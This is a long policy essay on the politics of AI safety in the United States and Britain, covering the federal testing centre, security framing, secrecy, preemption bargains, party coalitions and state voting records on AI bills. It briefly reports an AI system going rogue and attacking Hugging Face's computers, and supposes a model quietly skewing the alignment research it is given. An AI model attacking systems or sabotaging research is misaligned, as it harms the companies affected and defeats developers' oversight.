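Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described an office whose advice nobody had to follow, although nobody was trying to abolish it. The administration had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, a far stronger measure than anything Biden required of an AI company. The centre seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, but senior officials and business leaders with access to the president made the decision among themselves. Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety work, so its sympathy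 for the centre is unsurprising, but its comparison with Britain is easy to check against OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their latest models. Those reports listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

The British institute also has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gives a wider funding gap, putting the American budget at one-eighth of the British. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Transformer added half of a $10 million federal loan to the centre's yearly $10 million. AP found that by November 2026 the American centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent head and was not publishing its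 research.

Congress has been friendlier. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would allow $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for that. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed at a hearing that the centre could use more resources. The vote is the best evidence for security reframing in the United States, since Republicans on a House committee voted without dissent to make permanent an office that Biden created. But they did so after AI models had proved capable of serious cyberattacks, which would have alarmed legislators whether the issue was called safety or security.

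The British and American institutes went into 2026 with similar mandates, but Britain's had money and a government that used its findings, while America's had three leaders in one year. A security mandate alone evidently doesn't determine how an institute fares. Moving the tests from safety officials to security officials also didn't answer David Sacks's objection, which was that overzealous testing could slow AI deployment regardless of which agency was in charge.

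### A race, and who runs the tests

The most common objection to presenting safety as security is that it encourages a race with China. If the main danger is that an enemy builds the technology first, building it quickly starts to look like a safety measure. Suppose testing a model takes two months, and officials believe a Chinese company is two months behind. An official who thinks mainly about rivalry will see the test as giving away the entire lead.

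American officials do describe AI as a race. On the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House declares that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that it intends to win. But officials didn't learn this language from safety advocates. In Paris, Vance talked about winning while dismissing safety, and investors had their own reasons for wanting to move fast.

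Advocates can also make security arguments that have less to do with China. Most of the threats Kyle listed involved criminals and people seeking weapons, and testing for them is worthwhile even if no other country is building AI. One reader of AE Studio's post pointed out that rivalry doesn't rule out agreements, since Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union despite his thorough hostility to it. American leaders could sign a deal with China if it served American interests and they could verify that China was keeping it.

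These are good replies to the charge that security language causes a race, but weaker replies to the worry that advocates will commit themselves to arguments they later have to oppose. For example, AE Studio told Republicans that alignment is how America stays ahead and that nobody needs to slow down. If it concluded in 2027 that companies should stop training larger models, it would have to go back to the same offices and argue against its own pitch.

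Others object to the agencies that take charge when safety is presented as security. When Britain renamed its institute, AI Now saw the government turning towards using advanced AI in defence and intelligence, and warned that weaknesses in the models could endanger national security. Later appointments fit AI Now's description of the government's direction. In September 2025 the institute got an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The White House was also planning to have three senior officials from the testing centre report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to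 White House* (2026).

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to decide in secret, which pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He is broadly right, though the Super Intelligence Force is not quite as military as that suggests. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* notes that one of the force's four leaders runs the Federal Trade Commission, whose main duties include consumer protection.

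Security agencies have money, secure computers and people who understand weapons. Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the testing centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and may be reluctant to accept that a profitable American model is dangerous. People quoted by AP thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre has not been moved so far.

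### Secrecy

Security agencies also keep secrets, and this concern has largely proved justified in the United States. The centre stopped publishing in June 2026. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. This secrecy prevents outside researchers from pointing out mistakes in the tests and voters from judging whether officials are too lenient with a company.

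Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to make one. But testers can report whether a model passed, and roughly how they found out, without publishing the instructions. The British institute, whose director had come from an intelligence agency, continued to share findings that companies then published. So particular American officials chose to stay silent, and members of Congress began asking about it in August.

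A country that regards its AI models as a security asset has a reason to keep them even from allies, as Britain has found. In a letter published in September 2026, the British institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By October, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology can't count on keeping access to it.

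### Loss of control without an enemy

Many alignment researchers worry most about a system that pursues the wrong goal without anyone directing it to do harm. Security officials are used to looking for an attacker, and here there isn't one. Britain's announcement of the renaming described only ways people might misuse AI. Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" was even narrower, because in mid-2025 nobody could demonstrate a serious loss of control outside a laboratory.

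Kyle did mention the danger in his statement to Parliament. Citing the international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he said risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore them. But he said this near the end, after discussing weapons and crime, and a busy official could easily have missed it.

Events then strengthened the case more than the wording had. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI had gone rogue and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next day Obernolte, a Republican, cited "the loss of control at OpenAI" as a reason to fund the testing centre properly, using the safety movement's own phrase to support a security bill. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to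 "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

Loss of control got onto the security agenda because it took the form of a cyberattack, with a victim and a break-in that investigators could trace. Forms that involve no break-in may not get onto that agenda. For example, a model could quietly skew the alignment research its developers have asked it to do, or a company could hand over one decision after another to systems it no longer checks. A cyber agency would have no incident to investigate in either case, and the people most likely to notice are alignment researchers with access to the model.

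## The case for support in both parties, and the case for relying on one

A researcher who notices that kind of fault can't make a company fix it. That usually takes a law, and neither party can now pass a federal one alone. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Donald Trump remains president until January 2029.

Democrats will control 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress (CBS News, 2026). By late November, they had also won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Three House seats were still open at the start of December, with two awaiting runoffs in Louisiana and one awaiting a recount in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

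### The votes a federal law needs

Senators can debate most bills indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. If a bill passes Congress, the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and nobody was absent.

| Way of passing a bill | Senate | House | President |
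|---|---|---|---|
| Under the present rules | 60 votes, so 4 Republicans | 218 votes, so none | Must accept it |
| If Democrats end the filibuster | 51 votes, so none | 218 votes, so none | Must accept it |
| Over a veto | 67 votes, so 11 Republicans | 290 votes, so 31 Republicans | Not needed |

Democratic defections would increase the number of Republican votes needed. In the imaginary vote on testing frontier models, two Democrats refused to support the bill without a bias audit. If two of the 56 Democratic senators did the same, the sponsors would need six Republican senators. The House is easier, because Democratic leaders could lose the votes of 41 of their own members and still pass a bill.

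Democrats may yet change the filibuster rules. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, kept his post by 38 votes to 12 against a challenger who had promised to end the filibuster, and then said that his colleagues would discuss doing so. The conservative site RedState reported this in *DOJ Veteran Calls Schumer's Bluff on Ending the Filibuster* (2026), which quotes a former Justice Department lawyer who expects Democrats to keep the filibuster because laws passed with 51 votes mean little without the 67 needed to override a veto. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) describes five possible reforms and also notes that the veto could make any of them ineffective until 2029.

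Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, already avoids the filibuster. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged Democrats to use it where they can, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). Democrats might be able to use it to get more money for the federal testing centre, but almost certainly couldn't use it to make companies test their models before release, because that is regulation, not budgeting. Trump could veto either measure.

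A safety bill needs the support of either four Republican senators and Trump or 42 Republicans in Congress willing to defy him. Anyone who wants a federal law before 2029 has to decide which Republicans to approach.

### A bargain with the tech right

The tech right and the large AI companies want relief from state AI laws because a company that serves the whole country may have to follow different rules in each state. In 2025, after leaving the Trump administration, Dean Ball proposed that Congress grant some of this relief in return for federal duties on AI developers. He explained the idea in *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and published a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

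Under Ball's draft, companies that spend enough on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. Companies whose language models have enough users would have to publish a "model specification" setting out how they intend the model to behave, what limits or biases they have imposed on it, and what they change for children. Some companies would meet only one of these thresholds. Safe Superintelligence plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence, so it would have to explain its safety testing but would have no users to require a model specification. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably have to publish a model specification but not its safety testing.

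In return, for three years no state could pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. States could still decide how schools or therapists use AI, and general laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection would still apply. The ban would expire after the three years, but the companies' duties would be permanent.

Ball took the idea of publishing specifications partly from the order on "woke AI", which he had helped to draft. The same document could be searched by conservatives for political bias and by safety researchers for dangerous instructions. But because discrimination is one of the four subjects, much of the burden of the bargain would fall on civil rights groups, which would lose the chance to get state laws on biased algorithms passed and gain little from disclosures about bioweapons.

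A week later, Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* urged safety advocates to negotiate but ask for more. Much of Ball's section on frontier models repeated what California had just required, and Leicht didn't think that was enough for safety groups to risk their alliances. He wanted at least light testing before release or minimal regulation of the companies themselves. In return, safety advocates would have to keep rules on other harms out of the bill and accept preemption that covered more than frontier safety.

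Leicht's main reason was that he expected the politics to get worse. As people encounter AI in their own lives, they worry about their jobs and their children, and neither worry leads naturally to support for tests for loss of control. He thinks safety advocates are gaining on the people who want to speed AI up, but that the advocates are misled by this progress because both groups are becoming marginal in a much larger argument about technology.

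Many safety advocates would rather join that larger argument and add their own clauses to popular bills. Leicht thinks those clauses will be dropped first. The industry could tempt child-safety groups to drop a clause on the federal testing centre, just as it could tempt safety groups to drop a bias audit, and few voters would notice.

Leicht also worried about Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, among others. He imagined its staff calling congressional offices, mentioning $100 million, and listing safety groups to avoid. A threat like this works best on subjects that few voters follow, so it might scare legislators away from frontier safety without affecting what they do about children. Other campaigners could also start leaving safety groups out of meetings to avoid becoming targets of the super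 PAC's spending.

The bargain has some historical support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress overrides state laws, it typically puts a federal rule in their place, and that federal regulation is most likely when supporters of regulation and an industry coalition can compromise. But Ball himself accepts the argument that preemption works best where people broadly agree on the right rules, and there is no such agreement on AI.

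Leicht's advice on how to negotiate is harder to accept. He recommended starting in private, with the groups that had the fewest commitments to allies. Other organisations could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting the deal. Such deals may get made this way, but a civil rights group would fear exactly this from an alliance with safety advocates. If the talks leaked and the bill then failed, the safety groups would have lost allies and gained nothing. Leicht acknowledges the danger, and thinks they could hold back their riskiest commitments until success looked likely.

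In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill along these lines, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would require transparency and reports of critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, and have independent organisations verify what companies do. In exchange, it would restrict state regulation of AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* contrasts the three-year period with the ten-year freeze that Congress considered in 2025, and describes the audits and the shorter period as an attempt to make the trade politically workable.

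According to ArcaMax, Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though nothing in the text distinguished this from preemption. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, and state laws on the use of AI would remain in force. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, the kind of disclosure that people in both AI safety and AI ethics want.

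LawAI, a group that studies AI and the law, wrote that the draft was a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". It opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

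Congress can grant preemption only once, so safety advocates are competing with other groups that want something in return for it. In 2026 the White House was negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over a package that would combine preemption with online safety rules for children, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. R Street, a free-market group, criticized the reported deal, arguing that preemption did not justify a set of unconstitutional laws that invade people's privacy. If such a deal passed, the industry would already have preemption and little reason to accept rules on frontier models.

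The November elections may have increased what the industry must concede to get preemption. Leicht writes in *The Night Before Preemption* that supporters of preemption are running out of time, while safety advocates believe that time is on their side. Supporters now need the consent of two Democratic majorities, which should help anyone in those majorities who wants strong federal rules in return. But the Democrats negotiating the concessions may prefer to seek measures on jobs or children, as Leicht feared.

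### An alliance with the populist right

Populist Republicans are already suspicious of the AI companies, so an alliance with them doesn't require the industry's consent. In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, tried to recruit them at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. JD Vance had made his name partly through speeches at earlier conferences, and Senator Josh Hawley spoke at this one. Miller thought safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were ignoring possible allies in the party that then controlled the presidency and Congress.

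In his speech, he argued that superintelligence would ruin five things conservatives value, starting with human survival. He said developers don't understand the systems they train, and that the heads of the major AI companies have themselves warned of extinction. Because he had found that many people dismiss this danger as speculative or distant, he spent most of the speech on what would happen to education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived.

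Miller built each argument on something his audience already believed. He said people who want secure borders should also defend their "digital borders", because AI systems would take Americans' jobs, multiply faster than any immigrant population and never assimilate. He said AI tutors would teach children the secular and left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and that every family would depend on government welfare once there was no work left. He also argued that AI companions would make human partners seem inadequate, and that the industry was building itself a false god.

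The argument about tutors turns the complaint about "woke AI", which opponents have used against safety work, into a reason to stop the technology. Miller wanted governments to shut down superintelligence development everywhere through strict regulation and treaties, and the public to treat it as evil. He answered the objection that China would carry on by saying that the two countries are racing towards a cliff, so neither would want to cheat on an agreement to stop. But a government that doubts the danger, or thinks it can stop just short of it, still has a reason to cheat.

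By his own account, Miller's speech drew good questions from the audience and interest from conservative media, including an interview for Steve Bannon's *War Room*. He was a conservative talking to other conservatives, which AE Studio had considered an important advantage. The same speech would repel most Democrats, because he treated immigration as a threat and described the people building AI as "our political enemies". A coalition of both parties would need somebody else to address Democrats.

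Others in the safety movement doubted that national conservatives wanted the same things as safety advocates. Limits on how people use AI would address many of the conference's complaints, such as those about sexualised chatbots and lost jobs, but a law against AI companions would do nothing about a dangerous model inside a laboratory. One critic asked why nationalists, some of whom want the United States to leave the United Nations, would support a worldwide agreement on computing power. A defender of the alliance replied that allies need only agree that companies should stop building AI that matches human abilities. That is a good answer for advocates who want a halt, but much less help to those who want alignment research and a well-run testing agency.

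### Why the two alliances conflict

The tech right wants preemption of state AI laws in return for its support, but many populists oppose preemption because it would take power from the states. A safety group that negotiates over preemption risks losing Bannon's followers. If it campaigns alongside them against preemption, the industry has less reason to trust it and more reason to fund its opponents.

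The two factions also offer different things. Leicht describes the tech right as a source of money, expertise and business connections, but not of votes, because software engineers are few and mostly live in a state Republicans won't win. The tech right therefore does best on subjects the rest of the party ignores. Populists have voters in states that matter to Republican majorities, which gives them influence in Congress. They might supply the four Republican senators a safety bill needs, but Trump might then veto it on the advice of people closer to the technology industry.

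Leicht thinks safety advocates would be unwise to help drive the tech right out of the administration, despite its hostility to them. He expects its replacements to be populists who understand the technology less well and would mostly want to slow its use at work. A bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had encouraged some safety advocates, but Leicht points out that a senator risks little by proposing a bill that is unlikely to pass, and might act differently in government. He adds that while Republicans disagree about AI, outsiders can use one faction to delay the other, which they could no longer do if populists controlled both the White House's policy and the party's votes in Congress.

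How convincing this argument is depends on what someone thinks would make AI safer. Leicht accepts that people who think almost any slowdown helps should prefer populists. If safety depends more on recognising dangerous capabilities and responding sensibly, technical knowledge matters more, and he thinks the tech right has it.

He assumed that populists were the only realistic replacement for the tech right. That looks weaker than it did in 2025, because after the cyber incidents of 2026 much of the authority over frontier models went to security officials instead.

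### Agreement without shared reasons

Another approach is to make a demand that people in different factions can support for their own reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

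The demand was a single sentence. A short introduction listed concerns ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction, without ranking them, so a nationalist worried about work and a computer scientist worried about loss of control could both sign it. A bill would have to specify who decides when scientists agree, how inspectors would recognise a forbidden project, and whether the ban should begin before China accepts one. Each of these decisions would probably lose some signatories' support.

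Coalitions like this find it easier to stop bills than to pass them. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes how child-safety groups, Bannon and other Trump supporters, AI safety advocates and left-wing politicians like Bernie Sanders stayed united through two attempts at preemption in 2025. Leicht considers this the easy case, because a ban on state laws threatened every group's favourite proposal, whereas people who care mainly about jobs don't need a rule on frontier models. Senate rules also make it easier to block a bill than to pass one, since 41 senators can keep debate open.

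Public First Action is a more permanent attempt to work with both parties. Two former House members, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. One affiliated super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, backs Democrats, and another, Defending Our Values, backs Republicans. This lets a Republican candidate take the group's help without appearing beside Democrats, and candidates from the two parties don't have to agree on why AI needs rules. Leading the Future also has a separate committee for Democrats, so opponents of regulation can use the same design.

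Public First supports state and local AI laws, and says it opposes federal efforts to freeze them "without adequate federal safeguards". It could therefore accept a bargain like Leicht's if the federal rules were strong enough. The New Republic said the group might still conflict with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that critics say would override state laws.

The group's dependence on Anthropic is a weakness because opponents can call the group one AI company's campaign against its rivals. Leicht also doubts that safety donors can offset the threat from a much richer super PAC. They can defend a few legislators but can't promise to defend everyone, and many politicians would rather keep AI money out of their elections. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, told The New Republic that he would prefer that none of these committees existed but was glad some of the money supported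 regulation.

### The case for choosing one party

People who favor relying on one party doubt that neutrality can last once enough voters care about AI. By this reasoning, a safety movement that spends years balancing the parties against each other may find in 2028 that both have taken positions without its input.

In *AIPolitics 19*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders restates his earlier argument that AI will become political mainly by activating existing divisions. He expects it to become a partisan issue the way trade and immigration did. Existing coalitions absorbed those issues, so no new coalitions formed around them.

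The economist Arnold Kling objected to Saunders's more recent claim that AI cuts across the divide between cosmopolitans and populists, and Saunders concluded that the two of them were describing different people. Among donors, political staff and policy experts, AI does divide allies. The technology investor Reid Hoffman and Bernie Sanders, for example, both oppose Trump but are far apart on AI. But most voters rank AI well below inflation, health care or immigration, and among them dislike of AI joins the set of opinions their side already holds.

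By the figures Saunders cites, that is happening more on the left. In the spring of 2026 about 20% of Democrats had a favourable view of AI and 56% an unfavourable one, while Republicans were evenly split at 33% each. Saunders thinks graduates fear that AI will make their degrees worth less, and that Democrats also dislike AI because they associate it with Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and David Sacks. He admits that the first explanation has a problem, because the hostility comes mainly from older, whiter Democrats, while the younger and more educated ones, whose degrees may be most at risk, are slightly more favourable.

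Saunders predicts that voters will judge AI through loyalties they already have, though he doesn't tell advocates to pick a side. If he is right, advocates may have little power to keep the issue neutral, but they can still influence whether one party takes it seriously. An issue that neither party owns can have mild support from 80 senators and never reach a vote. When a party owns an issue, it puts the issue in its platform and gives it staff and committee time, and its politicians worry about losing primaries over it.

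For anyone who accepts this argument, the Democrats are the obvious choice in 2026. Their voters are more hostile to AI, they control both houses of Congress, and progressive groups already treat the AI industry as an opponent. Abigail Bellows of Common Cause, which campaigns against money in politics, told The New Republic that anger about data centres and "other AI overreach" would help to drive the next round of reform. McGlynn said that Leading the Future had begun the year trying to frighten politicians and was now "on the back foot". In a poll the magazine cited, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats could expect to gain votes by fighting unpopular companies, which is a more dependable motive than concern about future catastrophes.

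Democrats could also use Trump's veto against him. Common Dreams' *After Blue Tsunami, It's Time for Democrats to Destroy the Senate Filibuster*, which is not about AI, argues that the party should pass popular bills alone and make him either sign them or take the blame. Tomasky (2026), in *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, warns that if Democrats do nothing about the filibuster, they will fail and help elect another Republican president in 2028. For AI, this approach would mean sending Trump a bill requiring tests before release. If he vetoed it after a year in which AI systems had broken into real companies, Democrats would have a strong argument for the next election.

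The Affordable Care Act of 2010 shows that one party can pass a large and lasting law. No Republican voted for the final bill, and it survived years of repeal attempts. But Democrats held the presidency at the time and had recently held 60 Senate seats. Republicans have also weakened the law by letting tax credits for its insurance plans expire, and restoring them is one of the new majority's first aims, according to The Korea Times.

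Support from one party is already enough to protect state AI laws in Congress, because a Democratic majority in either house can block a bill that would override them. An advocate who mainly wants to keep California's rules in force therefore doesn't need Trump to sign a bill.

### What half the electorate can deliver

Supporters of a cross-party coalition reply that the support of half the electorate may bring publicity without legislation. One person in the safety movement called this a dangerous outcome, because hearings, speeches and a paragraph in a party platform would make alignment researchers feel important without getting them the policies they need. He also feared that activists might come to depend on the fight, as he thought some environmentalists had, and lose interest in compromises that would end it.

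A Democratic safety law that Trump opposes would have to wait until at least January 2029. Passing it would also require a Democrat to win the presidency, the party to keep Congress, and either 60 Democratic senators or an end to the filibuster. If dangerous AI arrives before then, the law would come too late.

Vetoes could make the eventual law harder to keep. Until Trump rejects a testing bill, a Republican senator can support it without opposing the party. After a veto, Republican voters have a clear signal that their party opposes the bill, and the senator has to explain why he disagrees with the president. That would help create the partisan divide that advocates of a one-party strategy consider inevitable, and give the next Republican government a reason to repeal whatever Democrats had passed.

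Democrats might also take up an issue other than AI safety. Their voters are angry about jobs, electricity bills and the power of billionaires, and the party could respond to all of these without requiring tests of frontier models. Leicht's warning about clauses that allies will trade away applies just as much within a party. A Democratic leader who needs a union's support for a bill on automation has little reason to risk the bill by insisting on a rule about loss of control.

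Choosing the Democrats would also mean giving up on some of the angriest voters. Saunders finds that opposition to data centres has been more rural and Republican than urban and Democratic. In Festus, Missouri, voters voted out half the city council over a data centre. Saunders compares AI with social media, which educated elites also built and profited from, and which became mainly a right-wing grievance.

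Saunders expects one of two developments to decide whether ordinary voters divide over AI. The first is a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points with a clear story blaming AI, a condition he takes from Andy Hall's work. The second is the continued spread of the revolt against data centres. If either happens and voters still haven't divided over AI within an election or two, he writes, then the new division he described was only a dispute among donors.

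## Did the link with fairness cost safety support? Evidence from legislatures

Legislators have to take sides on AI earlier than most voters do, and their votes are recorded. State voting records are fairly good evidence that Republicans turn against some AI bills when the debate centres on racial bias. They are much weaker evidence that this hostility spreads to bills about catastrophic risk, which is the fear behind the case for separation.

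In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why Republicans and Democrats often voted together on state AI legislation between 2019 and 2022, and what might end that cooperation. They surveyed legislators about their beliefs, then used hearings, speeches and votes to reconstruct how five bills became law, treating two related Illinois bills as a single case.

### What state legislators believed

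In December 2021 the team emailed 7,355 state legislators and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

Respondents to the survey chose which of two statements came closer to their view. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and its social and ethical risks would not be too hard to address. The second was that those risks were a major concern that innovators needed to take more seriously. Overall, 73% chose the second, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI immediately, again with no significant difference between the parties.

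The parties did disagree about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and just 8% would have let companies regulate themselves.

These figures come from roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error on the six-point gap in concern would be about 16 points either way. The survey therefore found no clear difference between the parties, but that doesn't establish that they were equally worried. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is large enough to be real, unless the few legislators who replied were unusual in a way that affected one party more than the other.

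Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up government capacity and expertise in AI. A state office that tests frontier models needs both, so a proposal to create one could lose Republican votes even if nobody mentions bias.

The survey had no question about losing control of AI. The closest was about autonomous weapons, where 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the risks outweighed the benefits, one of the widest gaps in the survey. For police use of AI, the figures were 51% and 18%. The parties gave similar answers on self-driving cars and on software that recommends products and posts. Advocates who present safety as a defence matter may therefore be linking it to a subject on which the parties already differ. But the question was about weapons that would protect American soldiers, and legislators might answer differently about enemy weapons.

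### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues describe four features of a bill that can trigger a partisan fight. A bill on hiring software can illustrate all four.

- **The definition of the problem.** The sponsor might say that applicants can't see how the software scores them, or that it marks down black applicants. Legislators have usually heard arguments about race before and know which side their party takes.
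- **The policy tool.** Telling applicants about the software is a light duty. Making employers report statistics, or giving a new agency power over them, invites the usual argument about the size of government.
- **The stakeholders.** A hearing with civil rights groups on one side and employers on the other looks like many earlier hearings. Academics are harder to place, and legislators in both parties ranked them second among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects.
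- **The policy subsystem.** This is an established field such as labour or criminal justice, with its own lobby groups, habitual arguments and preferred solutions. A bill that enters the field may inherit its divisions.

In 2019 AI had no established policy field of its own, so a bill's sponsor had some freedom to choose one. The team calls this choice "subsystem shopping". It resembles venue shopping, in which advocates look for the friendliest committee, court or agency, but here the sponsor chooses the bill's subject. The sponsor of the hiring bill could present it as labour law, civil rights law or a privacy measure, and the votes might differ depending on the choice. Security reframing is an attempt to do the same for catastrophic risk.

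### Five bills in three states

The original version of Idaho's HB 118 of 2019 required proof that software used to help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial was free from bias. At a House committee hearing, supporters said the software could let racial bias into bail decisions. Representative Hartgen denied that this kind of bias existed. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, also opposed the bill. He said the existing bail system was plainly unfair to people without money, whereas bias in the software was only a theoretical problem.

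The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, changed his argument and now said the main trouble was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. The bill narrowly passed the committee, and he offered to work on amendments. Once the requirement to prove the tools were free from bias was gone, Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The final version opened the tools' records to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

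Proving that software is free from bias is also technically difficult, and some opponents objected for that reason. Still, of the four cases, Idaho best supports the claim that fairness loses Republican votes, because the same legislature considered the same bill with and without the clause.

Illinois moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 it passed HB 2557 with support from members of both parties. The law required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, Democrats and some Republicans backed an amendment, HB 53, for employers who let AI alone decide which applicants got an in-person interview. Those employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed, rejected and hired. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended this as a small burden, with no fee or certificate, but a small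 group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

The amendment introduced both race and a new reporting duty, so the Illinois votes can't show which of them Republicans objected to. Most Republicans who switched sides may have objected only to the reporting duty.

Colorado legislators split along party lines over S 169, a 2021 bill that required insurers to test their use of data and algorithms for unfair discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified. The debate was largely about whether racial bias in insurance was a real problem and whether markets or government should correct it.

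The following year Colorado considered S 113, a bill on facial recognition. Bias was one concern among several, and six academics testified for restrictions. Only two witnesses testified against the bill, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The state's police chiefs also wanted to pause purchases until there was better guidance. The bill passed with some Republican votes, including several from legislators who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill.

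The facial recognition bill was stricter, because it paused purchases by police and schools, while the insurance bill had no enforcement provisions. So a general dislike of regulation can't explain why Republicans preferred the facial recognition bill. But that bill restricted the government, while the insurance bill restricted private companies. Many conservatives would welcome limits on what the police can buy and resent limits on what an insurer can do, whatever they think about racial bias.

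Jacobson and colleagues chose five bills that had become law because they wanted cases with full records of hearings and votes. Their method would miss any bill that failed because of a fairness clause, so they may have underestimated how much the link with fairness reduced support for safety. The survey and all five laws predate ChatGPT, and none of the laws concerns catastrophic risk. The researchers think cooperation has since become harder, but they base this on later opinion research and federal events, not on a second set of bills.

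They also warn that early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accepted it to prevent a stronger one. In Illinois, one Democrat worried that a notice would give employers an excuse to keep using biased software. Many of the safety laws that states passed later also rely on disclosure, so the large majorities for them don't prove that legislators would vote to delay the release of a dangerous model.

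### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado passed a much broader law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. According to Plural Policy's summary, *SB 24-205* (2024), the law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies could get some legal protection through steps such as assessing a system's effects every year and telling the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. The law was almost entirely about AI ethics and contained nothing about weapons or loss of control.

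Nine Democrats and no Republicans sponsored Colorado's SB 205. The House vote was close to party-line. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) records that Democrats voted for the bill by 39 to six and Republicans against it by 16 to two. The Senate was less divided. Five of its 12 Republicans voted yes on 3 May and four Democrats voted no, according to the member-by-member list in Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill*. After the House amended the bill, the Senate passed it again by 28 votes to seven (LegiScan, *CO SB205*, 2024), so at least five Republicans must have voted yes that time too.

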